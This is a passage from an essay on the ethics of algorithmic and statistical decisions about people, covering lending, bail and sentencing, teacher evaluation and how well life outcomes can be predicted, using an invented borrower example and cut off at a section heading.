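Holm's argument is most convincing for facts that already exist, like the one in his job example. A lender, however, is usually interested in the future. Chiao points out that some legal questions are about probability. A bail court, for example, has to decide whether the accused poses an elevated risk of fleeing, not whether he will flee. If a low risk of default is what qualifies someone for a loan, then statistics are evidence of whether that person qualifies. Ben could still object that the lender has misjudged his risk, but he would be objecting to which statistics it used.

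It is also unclear how much evidence from algorithms is bare statistical evidence. Holm counts a program's score of a diabetic patient's retinal scan as purely statistical, because it reports how often patients with similar scans had an eye disease. The scan looks individualised on Thomson's account, though, because the disease, if the patient has it, helped to cause the pattern in the image. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that the probabilities software computes are in some cases more than bare statistical evidence and can meet a court's standard of proof.

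Holm says he would find it hard to accept that hospitals should give up automated eye screening. He thinks the weakness of statistical evidence is one reason not to rely on it, but that accuracy or a shortage of specialists may outweigh that reason. He asks institutions that rely on such evidence despite its weakness to say so openly and justify their decision.

### The case for accepting statistics

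Holm quotes a thought experiment that counts against his own position. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, who wrote about statistical evidence in law, ask which of two court systems parents should choose for their children. One convicts only on evidence that philosophers would approve of, while the other has looser standards of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. The three writers would choose the second, and it is hard to imagine a parent choosing the first.

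Chiao turns this preference into a general argument. His "Anodyne Thought" is that there is always a reason to want accurate verdicts, which other values may outweigh but never cancel. So if an algorithm would make verdicts more accurate, courts have some reason to use it. He contrasts this with the "Powerful Intuition" that proving something about many people like you is very different from proving it about you. Chiao suspects that this intuition explains why many people would be uneasy about algorithmic judges even if the algorithms were fair, transparent and easy to understand. He does not share their unease and argues that the intuition is too weak to rule out such judges.

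He compares two bail hearings. In one, a judge defers to a score based on the defendant's age, sex and alleged offence, and orders detention. In the other, a judge considers the same three things along with the defendant's demeanour, criminal record, drug problems and lack of steady work, and also orders detention. The second judge seems to be looking at the individual. But a lack of steady work would be irrelevant unless people without it were more likely to abscond or offend, and that is a generalisation about other defendants. The main difference, in Chiao's view, is that somebody has tested the score's generalisations against data, whereas the judge's rest on personal experience and professional opinion. (Which of the two predicts better is an empirical question.)

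Chiao borrows a similar point about witnesses from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that all judgement relies on generalisation. Courts listen to eyewitnesses because people can usually recognise a face, remember it and report it accurately. If they couldn't, "I saw Jones hit the guard" would be worthless as evidence. Eyewitness evidence therefore also depends on a statistic, even if nobody in court mentions it.

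Schauer's argument shows that using generalisations cannot be what is wrong with bare statistics, but it does not show that all generalisations are alike. The eyewitness case relies on a generalisation about how reliably people see, which supports a report that Jones himself may have caused. In the prison yard case, the generalisation is about what the other prisoners did. Someone who thinks this difference matters can still trust the witness more than the statistic, but would have little reason to prefer the second bail judge to the score, because the judge also relies on generalisations about other defendants.

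Chiao also disputes the idea that statistics fail to track the truth. Sensitivity concerns what the evidence would have been if one case had gone the other way, but he proposes judging a way of deciding by its results over many cases. Convicting all hundred prisoners produces one wrong verdict, and acquitting them all produces 99. By that count, convicting them all is preferable even under the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

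He adds that the prison yard evidence looks useless only because the story begins when the prisoners are the only suspects. If the police had at first also suspected all 9,900 people in the surrounding town, checking who was in the yard would have cleared 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Chiao accepts that clearing people whom nobody suspected does not count in a test's favour. Similarly, three missed payments may distinguish Ben quite well from borrowers in general, but not at all from others who missed three.

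Courts already rely on statistics more than the puzzle cases suggest. They accept DNA matches from database searches, which are stronger evidence when the profile is rarer in the population, and they use statistics in mass injury claims where individual proof would cost too much. Rejecting statistical evidence can also seem unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented an analysis suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive the death penalty than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, holding that even if the analysis was sound, it did not show that any official had discriminated against him in particular.

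Enoch, Spectre and Fisher oppose relying on statistics alone in court because it weakens the incentive to obey the law. A prisoner who will be convicted for being in the yard has less to lose by joining the attack. Similarly, a borrower whose interest rate depends on his neighbours' defaults gains less by paying on time. Chiao replies that the size of this effect will vary, since people also obey the law out of moral conviction and social pressure. He adds that the effect would still have to be weighed against accuracy.

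Chiao and Holm are closer than they first appear, since Chiao claims only that accuracy always counts for something, and Holm agrees that it can prevail. They still disagree about whether someone has a complaint when an institution judges them accurately but from bare statistics. Holm thinks they do. Chiao doubts that the type of evidence matters in this way, and observes that an innocent man in prison is wronged no less if an eyewitness, rather than statistics, put him there.

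### Which group does Ben belong to?

Each of Ben's characteristics places him in a different reference class, the group whose frequencies the lender uses to judge him. There is therefore more than one statistic about him, though both sides tend to speak as if there were only one. Suppose Ben is self-employed and the lender has the following (invented) data on past borrowers.

| Reference class | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | 95 per cent interval |
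|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed three payments | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 27% to 33% |
| Missed three payments and were in hospital | 50 | 4 | 8% | 2% to 19% |
| Missed three payments, were in hospital and are self-employed | 4 | 2 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

Ben's risk is 30, 8 or 50 per cent depending on the row, and the lender's arithmetic is correct in all three. If the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, it will refuse Ben on the first and third rows and approve him on the second.

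The last column gives the range of underlying default rates that would fit the sample reasonably well. If the true rate for self-employed hospital patients were 7 per cent, two or more defaults among four borrowers would occur about one time in forty, and two or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 93 per cent. Almost any rate between those two is plausible. The borrowers in the third row resemble Ben most closely, but there are so few of them that the lender can learn hardly anything from their history. A single default more or fewer would have moved the rate from 50 per cent to 75 or 25.

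Statisticians would usually combine the rows rather than pick one. They might start with the hospital group's 8 per cent, count it as 20 extra borrowers and add the four who were self-employed. Twenty borrowers at 8 per cent contribute 1.6 defaults, so the estimate is (2 + 1.6) / (4 + 20), or 15 per cent. Counting the group as only five borrowers gives (2 + 0.4) / (4 + 5), or 27 per cent. This is a sensible compromise, but the answer depends on how closely the analyst thinks self-employed patients resemble other patients, and four cases are too few to establish that. With the cut-off at 20 per cent, Ben gets his loan under the first weighting but not under the second.

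Charles Shonubi was convicted in the United States of smuggling heroin through a New York airport eight times, but the police had weighed only the drugs from his last trip. Prosecutors estimated the total for sentencing from the average amount seized from other couriers arrested at the same airport. The appeal court rejected this because the figures were about drug trafficking generally and not about Shonubi. Chiao notes that the figures the trial court considered came from Nigerian couriers, and asks why it should not have looked at couriers who also collected road tolls for a living, or who were left-handed. He answers that courts have to choose some features and ignore others to treat like cases alike. If belonging to many groups were enough to rule out an inference about a person, nobody could infer anything about anyone.

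That reply is correct, but the lender must still defend its choice. As one way to assess that choice, Jorgensen suggests that it is reckless to harm someone because of a probability unless the probability is resilient, meaning that further information would be unlikely to change it much. Ben's 30 per cent is not resilient, because a single discharge letter would reduce it to 8 per cent. The more harm a decision would do, the more resilient the probability should be, so the lender has more reason to look for the letter before repossessing Ben's home than before sending him a reminder.

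### Treating someone as an individual

Judges and philosophers often say that people have a right to be treated as individuals. The phrase is hard to interpret, because in every row of the table Ben is treated as a member of some group.

On one account, associated with the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, an institution treats people as individuals if it uses all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, statistical or otherwise. The lender may then use default rates, but it fails to treat Ben as an individual if it could easily have learned about his stay in hospital and did not try. Much depends on what counts as reasonable, since a lender that can easily afford to telephone one borrower would spend a great deal telephoning a million. More information can also hurt the person it concerns. Jorgensen credits Lippert-Rasmussen with the warning that personalised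 treatment may be worse treatment. Ben's bank statements, for example, made him look unwilling to pay.

Jorgensen herself thinks that personalisation does not satisfy the right, because a court could tailor a sentence to dozens of a defendant's characteristics and still be treating him according to how others like him had behaved. She interprets the right as a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law, on which wrongdoing by some people does not justify extra burdens on others who resemble them. In criminal justice, a factor may therefore count against people only if they can control it and can know that it counts. If it also imposes burdens they cannot avoid, it must benefit those same people more than it burdens them. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be a step towards making a bomb, might qualify. Race, age, neighbourhood and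 having friends with arrest records would not.

Institutions often resist such openness because people might game the system. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only when people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is meant to indicate. Applicants who practise for a law school admission test improve the reasoning that the test measures. Likewise, borrowers who pay on time only to raise their credit scores are still doing what the scores are meant to predict.

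Her account is specific to criminal law, although she allows that its underlying moral claim may apply more widely. In lending, it would favour using missed payments over postcodes, because borrowers generally know that missed payments count against them and can usually avoid them. Ben could not avoid them, however. Because a factor that most people control may be beyond one person's control, a lender that took her conditions seriously would still have to ask about borrowers' circumstances.

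In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) objects that a fair distribution of burdens is not enough. She argues that the right protects people as people who make their own choices, and that in criminal justice it requires negative retributivism, the principle that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than they deserve for what they did. On this principle, adding time to a sentence because of a risk score is wrong, however accurate the score, because the offender has not committed the predicted crime. Sabera also doubts that anyone can separate the factors people control from those they do not. Defendants assessed with COMPAS, a risk tool used in many American courts, answer questions about their friends and how often they feel discouraged, and their answers may depend heavily on where they grew up. She would bar such predictions from punishment and policing, but would let governments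 use algorithms to study the causes of crime and design long-term policies to reduce it.

This rule is strict but narrow. It forbids punishing Jones for a future crime, but it does not settle what evidence could prove a past one. If he did attack the guard, the court would be punishing him for his own act, even if it knew only that he was in the yard. The rule also hardly applies to most lending, because refusing Ben a new loan on a forecast is not a punishment. Charging him a penalty or recording that he is dishonest is closer to punishment. If Sabera's principle applied to lenders, they could not justify either by pointing to what other borrowers with three missed payments had done.

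### The right to be an exception

An institution could respect all of these accounts and still apply a rule to someone the rule does not fit. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the fact that every rule has exceptions and that nobody can identify them all beforehand. A lender that knew the exceptions would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan propose that institutions should not presume that a rule suits a particular person, even if it is highly accurate overall. Before harming someone, an institution must take due care to rule out that the person is an exception, and the greater the potential harm, the more care it must take.

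Human decision-makers also rely on rules and averages, but their mistakes tend to vary. A manager at one firm may overlook an applicant whom a manager at another would hire. If both firms use the same program, both may reject the applicant, and so may every other firm that uses it. Exceptions are also hard to anticipate. Some people are exceptions because the data contains few others like them, and some because the model is too simple to capture the pattern they fit. Ben is an exception because the lender cannot observe the fact that sets him apart.

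Cen and Raghavan ask institutions to consider individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation means using more relevant information about the person, which would help Ben by moving him from the first row of the table to the second. But it can also increase uncertainty. In their example, a medical program that compares each patient with similar past patients starts using height and weight at every age instead of only current figures. The comparisons become closer, but fewer past patients match. Similarly, the lender was left with only four borrowers after adding self-employment.

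More data would solve that problem but not remove all uncertainty. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. Suppose the lender had records of 50,000 hospital patients instead of 50, and 8 per cent of them defaulted. The interval would shrink from 2–19 per cent to 7.8–8.2 per cent. The lender would then know the group's default rate almost exactly, but still not know whether Ben would default.

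More variables might explain some of those defaults, but others will depend on events that have not happened yet, such as whether Ben's illness returns or his largest customer goes bankrupt. Cen and Raghavan make the same argument about university admissions. The friends a student makes and whether she takes a part-time job will affect her results, but no application form can include either. A university also never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done, just as a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

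How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the harm. Cen and Raghavan imagine deciding at birth whether to confine someone for life because they might commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available then would leave far too much unknown to justify confinement. Sending a reminder letter requires much less certainty. American law makes a similar distinction in sentencing. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences and required courts in capital cases to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence, but mandatory minimum sentences remain for many lesser crimes.

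An institution can violate this right without making a mistake. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, it would wrong even the defendants whose sentences happened to be suitable. A lender that took proper care with Ben and still misjudged him would not have violated his right. The right is useful when nobody can prove an error. A defendant who is denied bail can never show that he would have turned up for trial, but he can ask what the court did to check that the rule suited him. Cen and Raghavan want the institution to have to answer that question, instead of leaving the defendant to argue against an average.

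The proposal sets no scale of harm and no level of certainty at which an institution may act, so two lenders could both claim to follow it and treat Ben differently. A lender also has to estimate the uncertainty in his case from other borrowers, which brings back the choice of reference class. The right can still require the lender to notice that its estimate is too weak for the decision and to look further.

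Cen and Raghavan allow an algorithm, rather than a human, to make the final decision if it takes uncertainty properly into account. For example, a program could suspend a refusal if the prediction's uncertainty interval is too wide. They see one advantage in human judges, who can respond to a fact that nobody anticipated, whereas most data-driven rules accept only a fixed set of inputs. A scorecard has this limit. A program built on a language model could read Ben's discharge letter, but only if the lender gave him a way to submit it.

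## Arguments about treating people as agents

Suppose the lender buys so much data that its forecasts are never wrong. It knows that Ana and Ben will make every payment next year and that Carl will miss several. Objections about accuracy or the choice of reference class would no longer apply. Some philosophers and lawyers would say the lender still owes its borrowers something, because they are agents, meaning people who act for reasons and can answer for what they do.

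### Dealing with people and managing them

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes towards other people. Someone with the participant attitude treats another person as a party to a relationship, and may resent an injury, feel grateful for a kindness or forgive a wrong. Someone with the objective attitude sees the other person as something to manage, treat or train. A nurse may take this attitude to a delirious patient because arguing with him is pointless.

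Strawson noticed that excuses work in different ways. "He couldn't help it" removes the reason for resentment but leaves the person a full participant, while "he's only a child" suggests that resentment was never appropriate. Ben could not help missing his payments, but he is still an adult who can explain himself.

This contrast supports an argument against deciding about someone from their record alone, even if the record is perfect. The first premise is that anyone who can give reasons for their conduct, and respond to other people's reasons, has a claim to take part in serious decisions about them. The second is that a lender that sets Carl's terms from a forecast alone merely manages him, as it might manage the risk of a flood. If both are true, the lender wrongs Carl even though its forecast is correct.

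A defender of the record can question both premises. Strawson allowed that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of involvement. A lender with a million customers hardly has a relationship with any of them, and few customers would want it to resent them. A lender can also treat someone as a participant by relying on a record. If it charges Carl a late fee because he broke an agreement he had signed, it holds him responsible for what he did, regardless of his family, looks or eloquence. This defence is weaker for a forecast, because Carl has not yet broken the agreement that the forecast concerns.

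The participant attitude also reduces people's privacy. To resent or forgive Ben, the lender has to find out why he did not pay, and Ben may not want to discuss his illness with a clerk. A borrower who fell behind after leaving a violent partner may be relieved that the lender looks only at payments.

But the privacy argument supports a sparse record better than a perfect one. The lender could make perfect forecasts only by collecting far more than payment dates, and Ben might prefer a phone call to handing over years of location data. The lender could also let borrowers explain themselves without requiring it, but this would not protect privacy completely, because if most people with a good excuse came forward, the lender might assume that those who stayed silent had none.

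### Cases and stories

In an article she discussed on the podcast Sage Sociology (2023), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat argues that algorithms and their data turn people into cases and obscure the narratives of their lives. A case is a set of attributes, like a row in a spreadsheet whose columns are the same for everyone. A narrative presents events in order, along with the setting, the other people involved and what the person was thinking.

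The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which depends on how an institution treats one person relative to others, from noncomparative justice, which depends on what each person is due regardless of what others receive. A judge who sent every jaywalker to prison for ten years would treat them equally but unjustly, and nobody could detect the injustice by comparing their sentences.

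What someone deserves usually depends on their intentions and the alternatives they had, and a table with the same columns for thousands of people seldom captures these. So an institution often cannot tell from its records what one person deserves. Better forecasts would not help, because a lender could know exactly what Carl will do next year without knowing why he withheld three instalments last year.

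Americans who argue about credit scores often tell stories about the people being scored. Opponents of counting medical debt point out that a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious did not choose the bill, and that a slow insurer may be to blame for the arrears. Legislators have defended older people who have thin credit files because they spent decades avoiding debt. Consumer advocates describe poor households that put off paying a heating bill in winter and intend to pay it in spring. In each story the record is accurate, but the circumstances change what it seems to show about the person.

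However, stories favour people who tell them well. Carl might talk his way out of a penalty if he is charming and educated, while Ana might be too embarrassed to mention that she lost her job. Listeners may also more readily believe someone whose life resembles their own. Cases make this favouritism easier to detect, since an auditor can check whether men and women with the same arrears paid the same penalties. The United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines in the 1980s to make sentences for similar crimes more uniform. The guidelines classify the offence and the defendant's criminal record, but lawyers and judges still tell stories about defendants' lives when they think the guidelines lead to an undeserved sentence.

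The danger of favouritism is a good reason not to replace records with stories, but a weaker reason to exclude stories altogether. The lender could waive penalties for any borrower who produces a discharge letter, however badly they explain themselves. That would add an "in hospital" column to the record and help Ben, but the next borrower might have a good excuse that fits no column.

### The statistical individual

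Another argument concerns whom the forecast describes. Philosophers have explained what makes someone the same person over time by the continuity of their body, their memories and character, or the life story they tell. A machine learning model can work without any of these. It represents what some philosophers call a "statistical individual", defined by the attributes that place someone in a reference class and the other attributes that people in that class usually have.

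Suppose a man had years of overdrafts, learned from them and now manages his money carefully. He sees the overdrafts as the reason he became reliable, but in a lender's model they may count only as signs of a future default. According to one argument, a decision about someone should concern them as a person with their own past and future, but a forecast connects the applicant with a future defaulter only through statistics. On this view, a lender that relies on the forecast has not really made a decision about him.

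Stated this way, the argument seems too strong. If a perfect forecast predicts that Carl will default, the person who defaults will be Carl, with the same body and memories. The man with the overdrafts can reasonably object to a model that is wrong about him, but a perfect model would have accounted for the change in him. People's stories about themselves can also be flattering. A predictor can also be useful without being part of anyone's story, since patients rarely think of their cholesterol level as part of who they are but still want their doctors to measure it.

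A stronger objection applies to predictors that people cannot understand. A Danish algorithm called ASTA estimated unemployed people's risk of staying out of work from 50 inputs, including whether they let the job centre text them, the average time of day of their meetings there, and the longitude of their home. Someone with a high score could not easily work out how it related to them, let alone contest it. The usual defence of behavioural records, that they hold people to what they did, does not justify using the longitude of someone's home.

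### Choice and the capacity to change

People can also act differently from how they acted in the past. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that respect for autonomy requires institutions to consider this capacity as well as a person's past choices. But a perfect forecast is still correct when people have the capacity to change. If Carl is going to reform in June, the forecast will include it. Someone can be sure that a friend will keep a promise and still accept that the friend could break it. So if the lender wrongs Carl, it must be because of what it does with the forecast.

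*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) adapts an argument about fair burdens from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. City officials have to remove hazardous waste from a crowded district. The removal will release some chemicals into the air, so they should fence off the site and warn residents to stay indoors. More generally, an institution that burdens some people to benefit others should, where possible, give those it burdens a chance to avoid the burden by choosing appropriately. Nobody can choose their childhood or their relatives' conduct, so an institution should not burden people because of forecasts that rest on such facts, even if the forecasts are accurate.

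The chapter applies this to the Opioid Risk Tool, a ten-item questionnaire published in 2005 to predict which patients will misuse painkillers. It counts a family history of substance abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse before adolescence, neither of which a patient can change. Its developer intended it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw treatment.

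Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, makes a related argument about criminal justice. Tools that predict reoffending may raise an offender's score because of financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence, or crimes by friends and relatives. Dancy argues that these tools may treat people as predestined to commit crime. She thinks inequality is only part of the problem, since there are independent reasons to want punishment to respond to people's choices. By choices she means how people behave when they have options they know about and have the resources to pursue. As early as 1927, a parole prediction tool included the nationality or race of the prisoner's father among its 21 factors.

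*Supervising Automated Decisions* proposes a rule for forecasts of what a person will do, including how they will perform as an employee. An institution may use such a forecast only if it is accurate and spreads errors evenly, if it rests solely on the person's own past acts, and if the person had enough opportunity to discover that those acts could have this result. The last condition resembles Jorgensen's demand that people be able to anticipate and avoid the predictors. Other forecasts, such as whether a patient will survive an operation, need only be accurate and spread errors evenly.

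Defenders of behavioural records can accept much of this. A payment history consists mostly of the borrower's own conduct, and it improves if she starts paying on time, whereas a history of parental neglect counts against someone at 60 as much as at 20. But people do not always choose their own conduct, as Ben's missed payments show. A lender that had to follow the rule and ignore unchosen causes of default would also lend more often to people who cannot repay, and would pass some of its losses on to other borrowers, who did not choose those losses either.

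Even if all of a lender's forecasts came true, that would not prove what borrowers would have done had the lender treated them differently. Suppose the lender predicts that Ana will default and charges her a higher rate, and she defaults because she cannot afford it. The forecast came true, but she might have repaid at the ordinary rate. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue in *Making a Murderer* that risk tools in criminal justice can also influence the behaviour they predict. They do not object to such tools in principle, but they want developers and users to ensure that the tools predict only behaviour that does not depend on the prediction, and to answer for any harm if they fail to do so.

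### Whose word counts

Suppose the lender's log shows that no transfer arrived on 1 March, but the borrower insists that she sent one and her bank blocked it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. One of her examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury will not believe. Fricker argues that, besides any harm that follows, this wrongs the speaker as a knower, a person who can give knowledge to others.

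A borrower knows something about her own conduct that the lender's log lacks. If the lender dismisses her claim to have made a transfer because it thinks people in debt are liars, it does her what Fricker calls a testimonial injustice, even if she never made the transfer. On this argument, the lender owes her a fair hearing however reliable its log is.

But a lender is not necessarily prejudiced if it trusts its log over everyone's word because logs are right more often. Records can also protect people from prejudice. A recording of what happened might have helped Tom Robinson more than any appeal to the jury to listen to him. The lender's defence works when the log and the borrower disagree about the same fact, such as whether the money arrived, but not when the question is what the borrower was trying to do.

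Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, describes a similar exclusion in court. She argues that modern law treats defendants as people who can form intentions, act on them and influence an open future. Courts examine defendants' mental and physical autonomy before holding them liable, and take most care in criminal cases because the penalties are severe. When judges rely on predictive algorithms, facts about statistically similar people displace knowledge of the defendant's own intentions and motives. Defendants then contribute less to the knowledge used to decide their liberty, and they struggle to dispute a model they cannot understand.

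Geddes does not conclude that courts should ban algorithms, and she warns against nostalgia for the traditional view, which she thinks takes too little account of the social causes of crime. There is also some support for records in her history. Pre-modern trials relied on the accused's local reputation and did not inquire into their state of mind. Someone with a bad name and few friends might have fared better if judged on a record of what they had done.

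### When like records hide unlike cases

A lender that decides from records will offer the same terms to two borrowers with the same payment history. This seems to satisfy the principle that institutions should treat like cases alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) accept the principle but argue that cases with similar records may differ in relevant ways that the records don't show.

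In one hypothetical case, a mortgage lender uses a model that predicts default accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another application is from a couple in a district that lenders historically refused to serve and that still has underfunded schools and few amenities. A third applicant poses the same credit risk but has not faced any comparable disadvantage. The model treats all three applications alike.

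Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call the background disadvantages structural injustice, meaning that institutions and social practices harm some groups by placing them in worse positions than others. This injustice affects both the contents of an application and whether the applicant will default. As long as the injustice persists, the model stays accurate, so the lender will not discover the problem by checking the model's forecasts. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that a fair procedure has to consider how injustice makes applicants different, and that decision-makers should sometimes suspend judgement and gather more information. In *Data Equals*, Koopman (2025) similarly argues that applying the same standard to everyone's data is not enough if the data obscures the differences that divide people.

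It is less clear what the lender should do. If it approves the single mother despite her risk, she may default and end up worse off. If it refuses her, it adds to a disadvantage she did not cause. A public guarantee for her loan might be fairer than either, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach agree that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm. Gathering more information about her childcare would intrude on the privacy that a sparse record protects. Still, their argument refutes the claim that treating people's records equally is enough to treat them equally.

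### What teachers could endorse

In 2007 Washington, D.C., sought to improve its public schools with a teacher-assessment tool called IMPACT. The city dismissed teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2 per cent in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. For many teachers, a large part of the score was a statistical estimate of how much they had contributed to pupils' annual test results. Supporters could say that the tool judged teachers by their performance rather than by how well they got on with administrators.

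Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, argue that the teacher-evaluation system IMPACT wronged teachers. They hold that respecting people as agents means treating them according to reasons they could reasonably endorse, either because the reasons fit their own values or because they are fair terms of cooperation. In their view, teachers could not reasonably endorse IMPACT, so dismissing them because of it failed to respect them. They judge whether people could endorse a system by how reliable it is, whether people are responsible for what it measures, and how much is at stake.

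The American Statistical Association reported that most studies attribute about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers, and warned that rankings based on such estimates are unstable. Poverty makes a teacher's contribution harder to isolate. In the city's wealthiest ward, nearly a quarter of pupils came from low-income families, compared with 88 per cent in the poorest. One teacher, Alyson Perschke, did so well when evaluators observed her lessons that they asked to film her as an example to others, but her test-based score pulled her overall rating down to average.

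A perfectly reliable measure could still fail the responsibility test. Rubel and colleagues imagine two teachers whose pupils really did learn little. One set unsuitable work, and the other taught in a classroom without air conditioning. They think teachers could not reasonably endorse a system that treated the two alike. But they accept that teachers could endorse losing their jobs for some reasons beyond their control, such as a fall in the city's population. The difference seems to be that a school with fewer pupils needs fewer teachers, whereas dismissing someone for working in a hot classroom does not improve teaching.

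The other tests are more demanding when the stakes are higher. Teachers might welcome even an unreliable score if the school showed it to them privately to help them improve, but they have more reason to reject it if it can end their careers.

Tennessee more clearly judged people on results they were not responsible for. The state required schools to use test results in evaluating all teachers, and the roughly half who taught subjects without such tests received a score for the whole school. Teresa Wagner, who taught physical education, and Jennifer Braeuner, who taught art, continued to receive excellent marks for their own lessons, but their schools' scores fell from the best possible to the worst. Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure. A court rejected their constitutional claims because the law required only a conceivable rational link between the policy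 and a legitimate aim.

Rubel and colleagues also think that people need to understand important decisions about them. They argue that teachers who know how a score works can change their methods or challenge the result, and that people have an interest in understanding what happens to them even if they can change nothing. In Houston, teachers could not check their scores because the company that produced them treated the method as a trade secret. The district also refused to correct mistakes, partly because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. A federal court found that this violated the teachers' right to a fair procedure.

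The endorsement test is persuasive about IMPACT because IMPACT did badly on every count. The test gives less guidance when people's interests conflict. A pupil might reasonably endorse a fairly unreliable system that removes more bad teachers, while a good teacher at risk of dismissal might reasonably reject it. Ben could reject a lending rule that ignores hospital stays, but other borrowers might object to paying for the staff who would check them.

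### Forecasts, blame and punishment

The argument from narrative applies mainly to blame and desert. It would count against calling Carl dishonest without knowing his reasons, but it gives him little ground to object if the lender only forecasts that he will not repay. Strawson's contrast also matters most for penalties and accusations, though it may extend to a forecast that causes someone to lose their home or liberty. The argument about the statistical individual concerns forecasts, since whoever missed last year's payments was a real person. It is the weakest of the five. The argument from choice applies to any forecast of conduct that an institution uses to impose a burden, and most strongly to punishment. Fricker's argument applies to both forecasts and blame whenever someone knows a relevant fact that the institution does not.

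Criminal sentences are difficult to classify because they often depend on both what an offender deserves and what he is predicted to do. Slobogin (2021) defends a system in which the offender's desert sets a range of sentences, and an expert parole board uses risk assessment tools to decide the length and kind of sentence within that range. If the range is right, a high-risk offender may serve longer than a low-risk one without serving more than he deserves.

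The case for letting risk affect a sentence within a range starts from the idea that nobody can determine exactly how much punishment an offender deserves. Christopher Lewis doubts that anyone can know the range is right, and argues that the same uncertainty prevents sentencing guidelines from guaranteeing that a sentence is not undeserved. He thinks judges should strongly prefer punishing too little to punishing too much, and should treat disadvantage as a reason for leniency. On his view, a deprived background that raises an offender's risk score may also reduce the punishment the offender deserves.

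In separate work, Castro and other co-authors argue that none of the main theories of punishment justifies a longer sentence just because someone is likely to reoffend, but they do allow officials to use such forecasts to allocate scarce supervision. A lender could similarly use its forecast about Carl to decide whether to telephone him before other borrowers.

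## Studies of how much records predict

Every real lender's forecasts are sometimes wrong. To measure how accurate forecasts are, researchers give a model people's earlier data, withhold what happened to those people next, and compare its predictions with the outcomes. These tests mostly concern what a person will do. They can help show whether a record is evidentially adequate, but not whether it is morally adequate.

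### The Fragile Families Challenge

An American study has followed several thousand children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Its researchers questioned the parents, the teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 competition in which 160 teams used this material to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", whether the family had suffered material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had joined a training scheme. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They saw the outcomes for half of the families,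 and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

Nobody predicted any of the six outcomes accurately. On a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect, the best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four. Many of them used complex machine learning, but a simple model with four variables did nearly as well. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

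The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to get the same families wrong. This makes it hard to blame the result on poor technique.

The data was far broader than a lender's file and included people's own accounts of their relationships and attitudes, which hardly any institution records. But it had no bank transactions, and the teams had to predict outcomes six years ahead. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the data and the time between them.

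### What a score of 0.2 means for one person

The scale is a version of R-squared, which compares two sets of errors:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions) / (total squared error from giving everyone the average).

A score of 0.2 therefore means that the model's squared error is 80 per cent of what it would be if everyone were given the average. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) reports that its models were at most 20 per cent better than that baseline. Squared error exaggerates the gain. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, so the typical error is still about 89 per cent of the baseline's. If guessing the average grade missed by 0.70 of a grade point (an invented figure), the winning model would miss by about 0.63. For the outcomes with a score of 0.05, the typical error shrinks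 by less than 3 per cent.

The same score looks better when the aim is to rank people. Suppose that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves and that R² is 0.2. About 29 in 100 of the people whom the model places in the riskiest tenth will end up in the worst-off tenth, compared with about 1 in 100 of those it places in the safest tenth. A school that can afford tutors for one child in ten would do much better choosing children by this ranking than by lottery. A lender that assumed everyone in the riskiest tenth would end up in the worst-off tenth would be wrong about 71 in 100 of them.

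*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy* points out that scores for yes-or-no outcomes are difficult to compare when some outcomes are rarer than others. In the Challenge's training data, 23 per cent of carers had joined a training scheme, but only 6 per cent of families had been evicted. A model that gave every family a 6 per cent chance of eviction would have an average squared error of only 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056, because it would be nearly right about the many families who kept their homes, but it would not identify the few who lost them. In the Challenge too, the large errors were concentrated among families who experienced the event.

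### Interviews with the families

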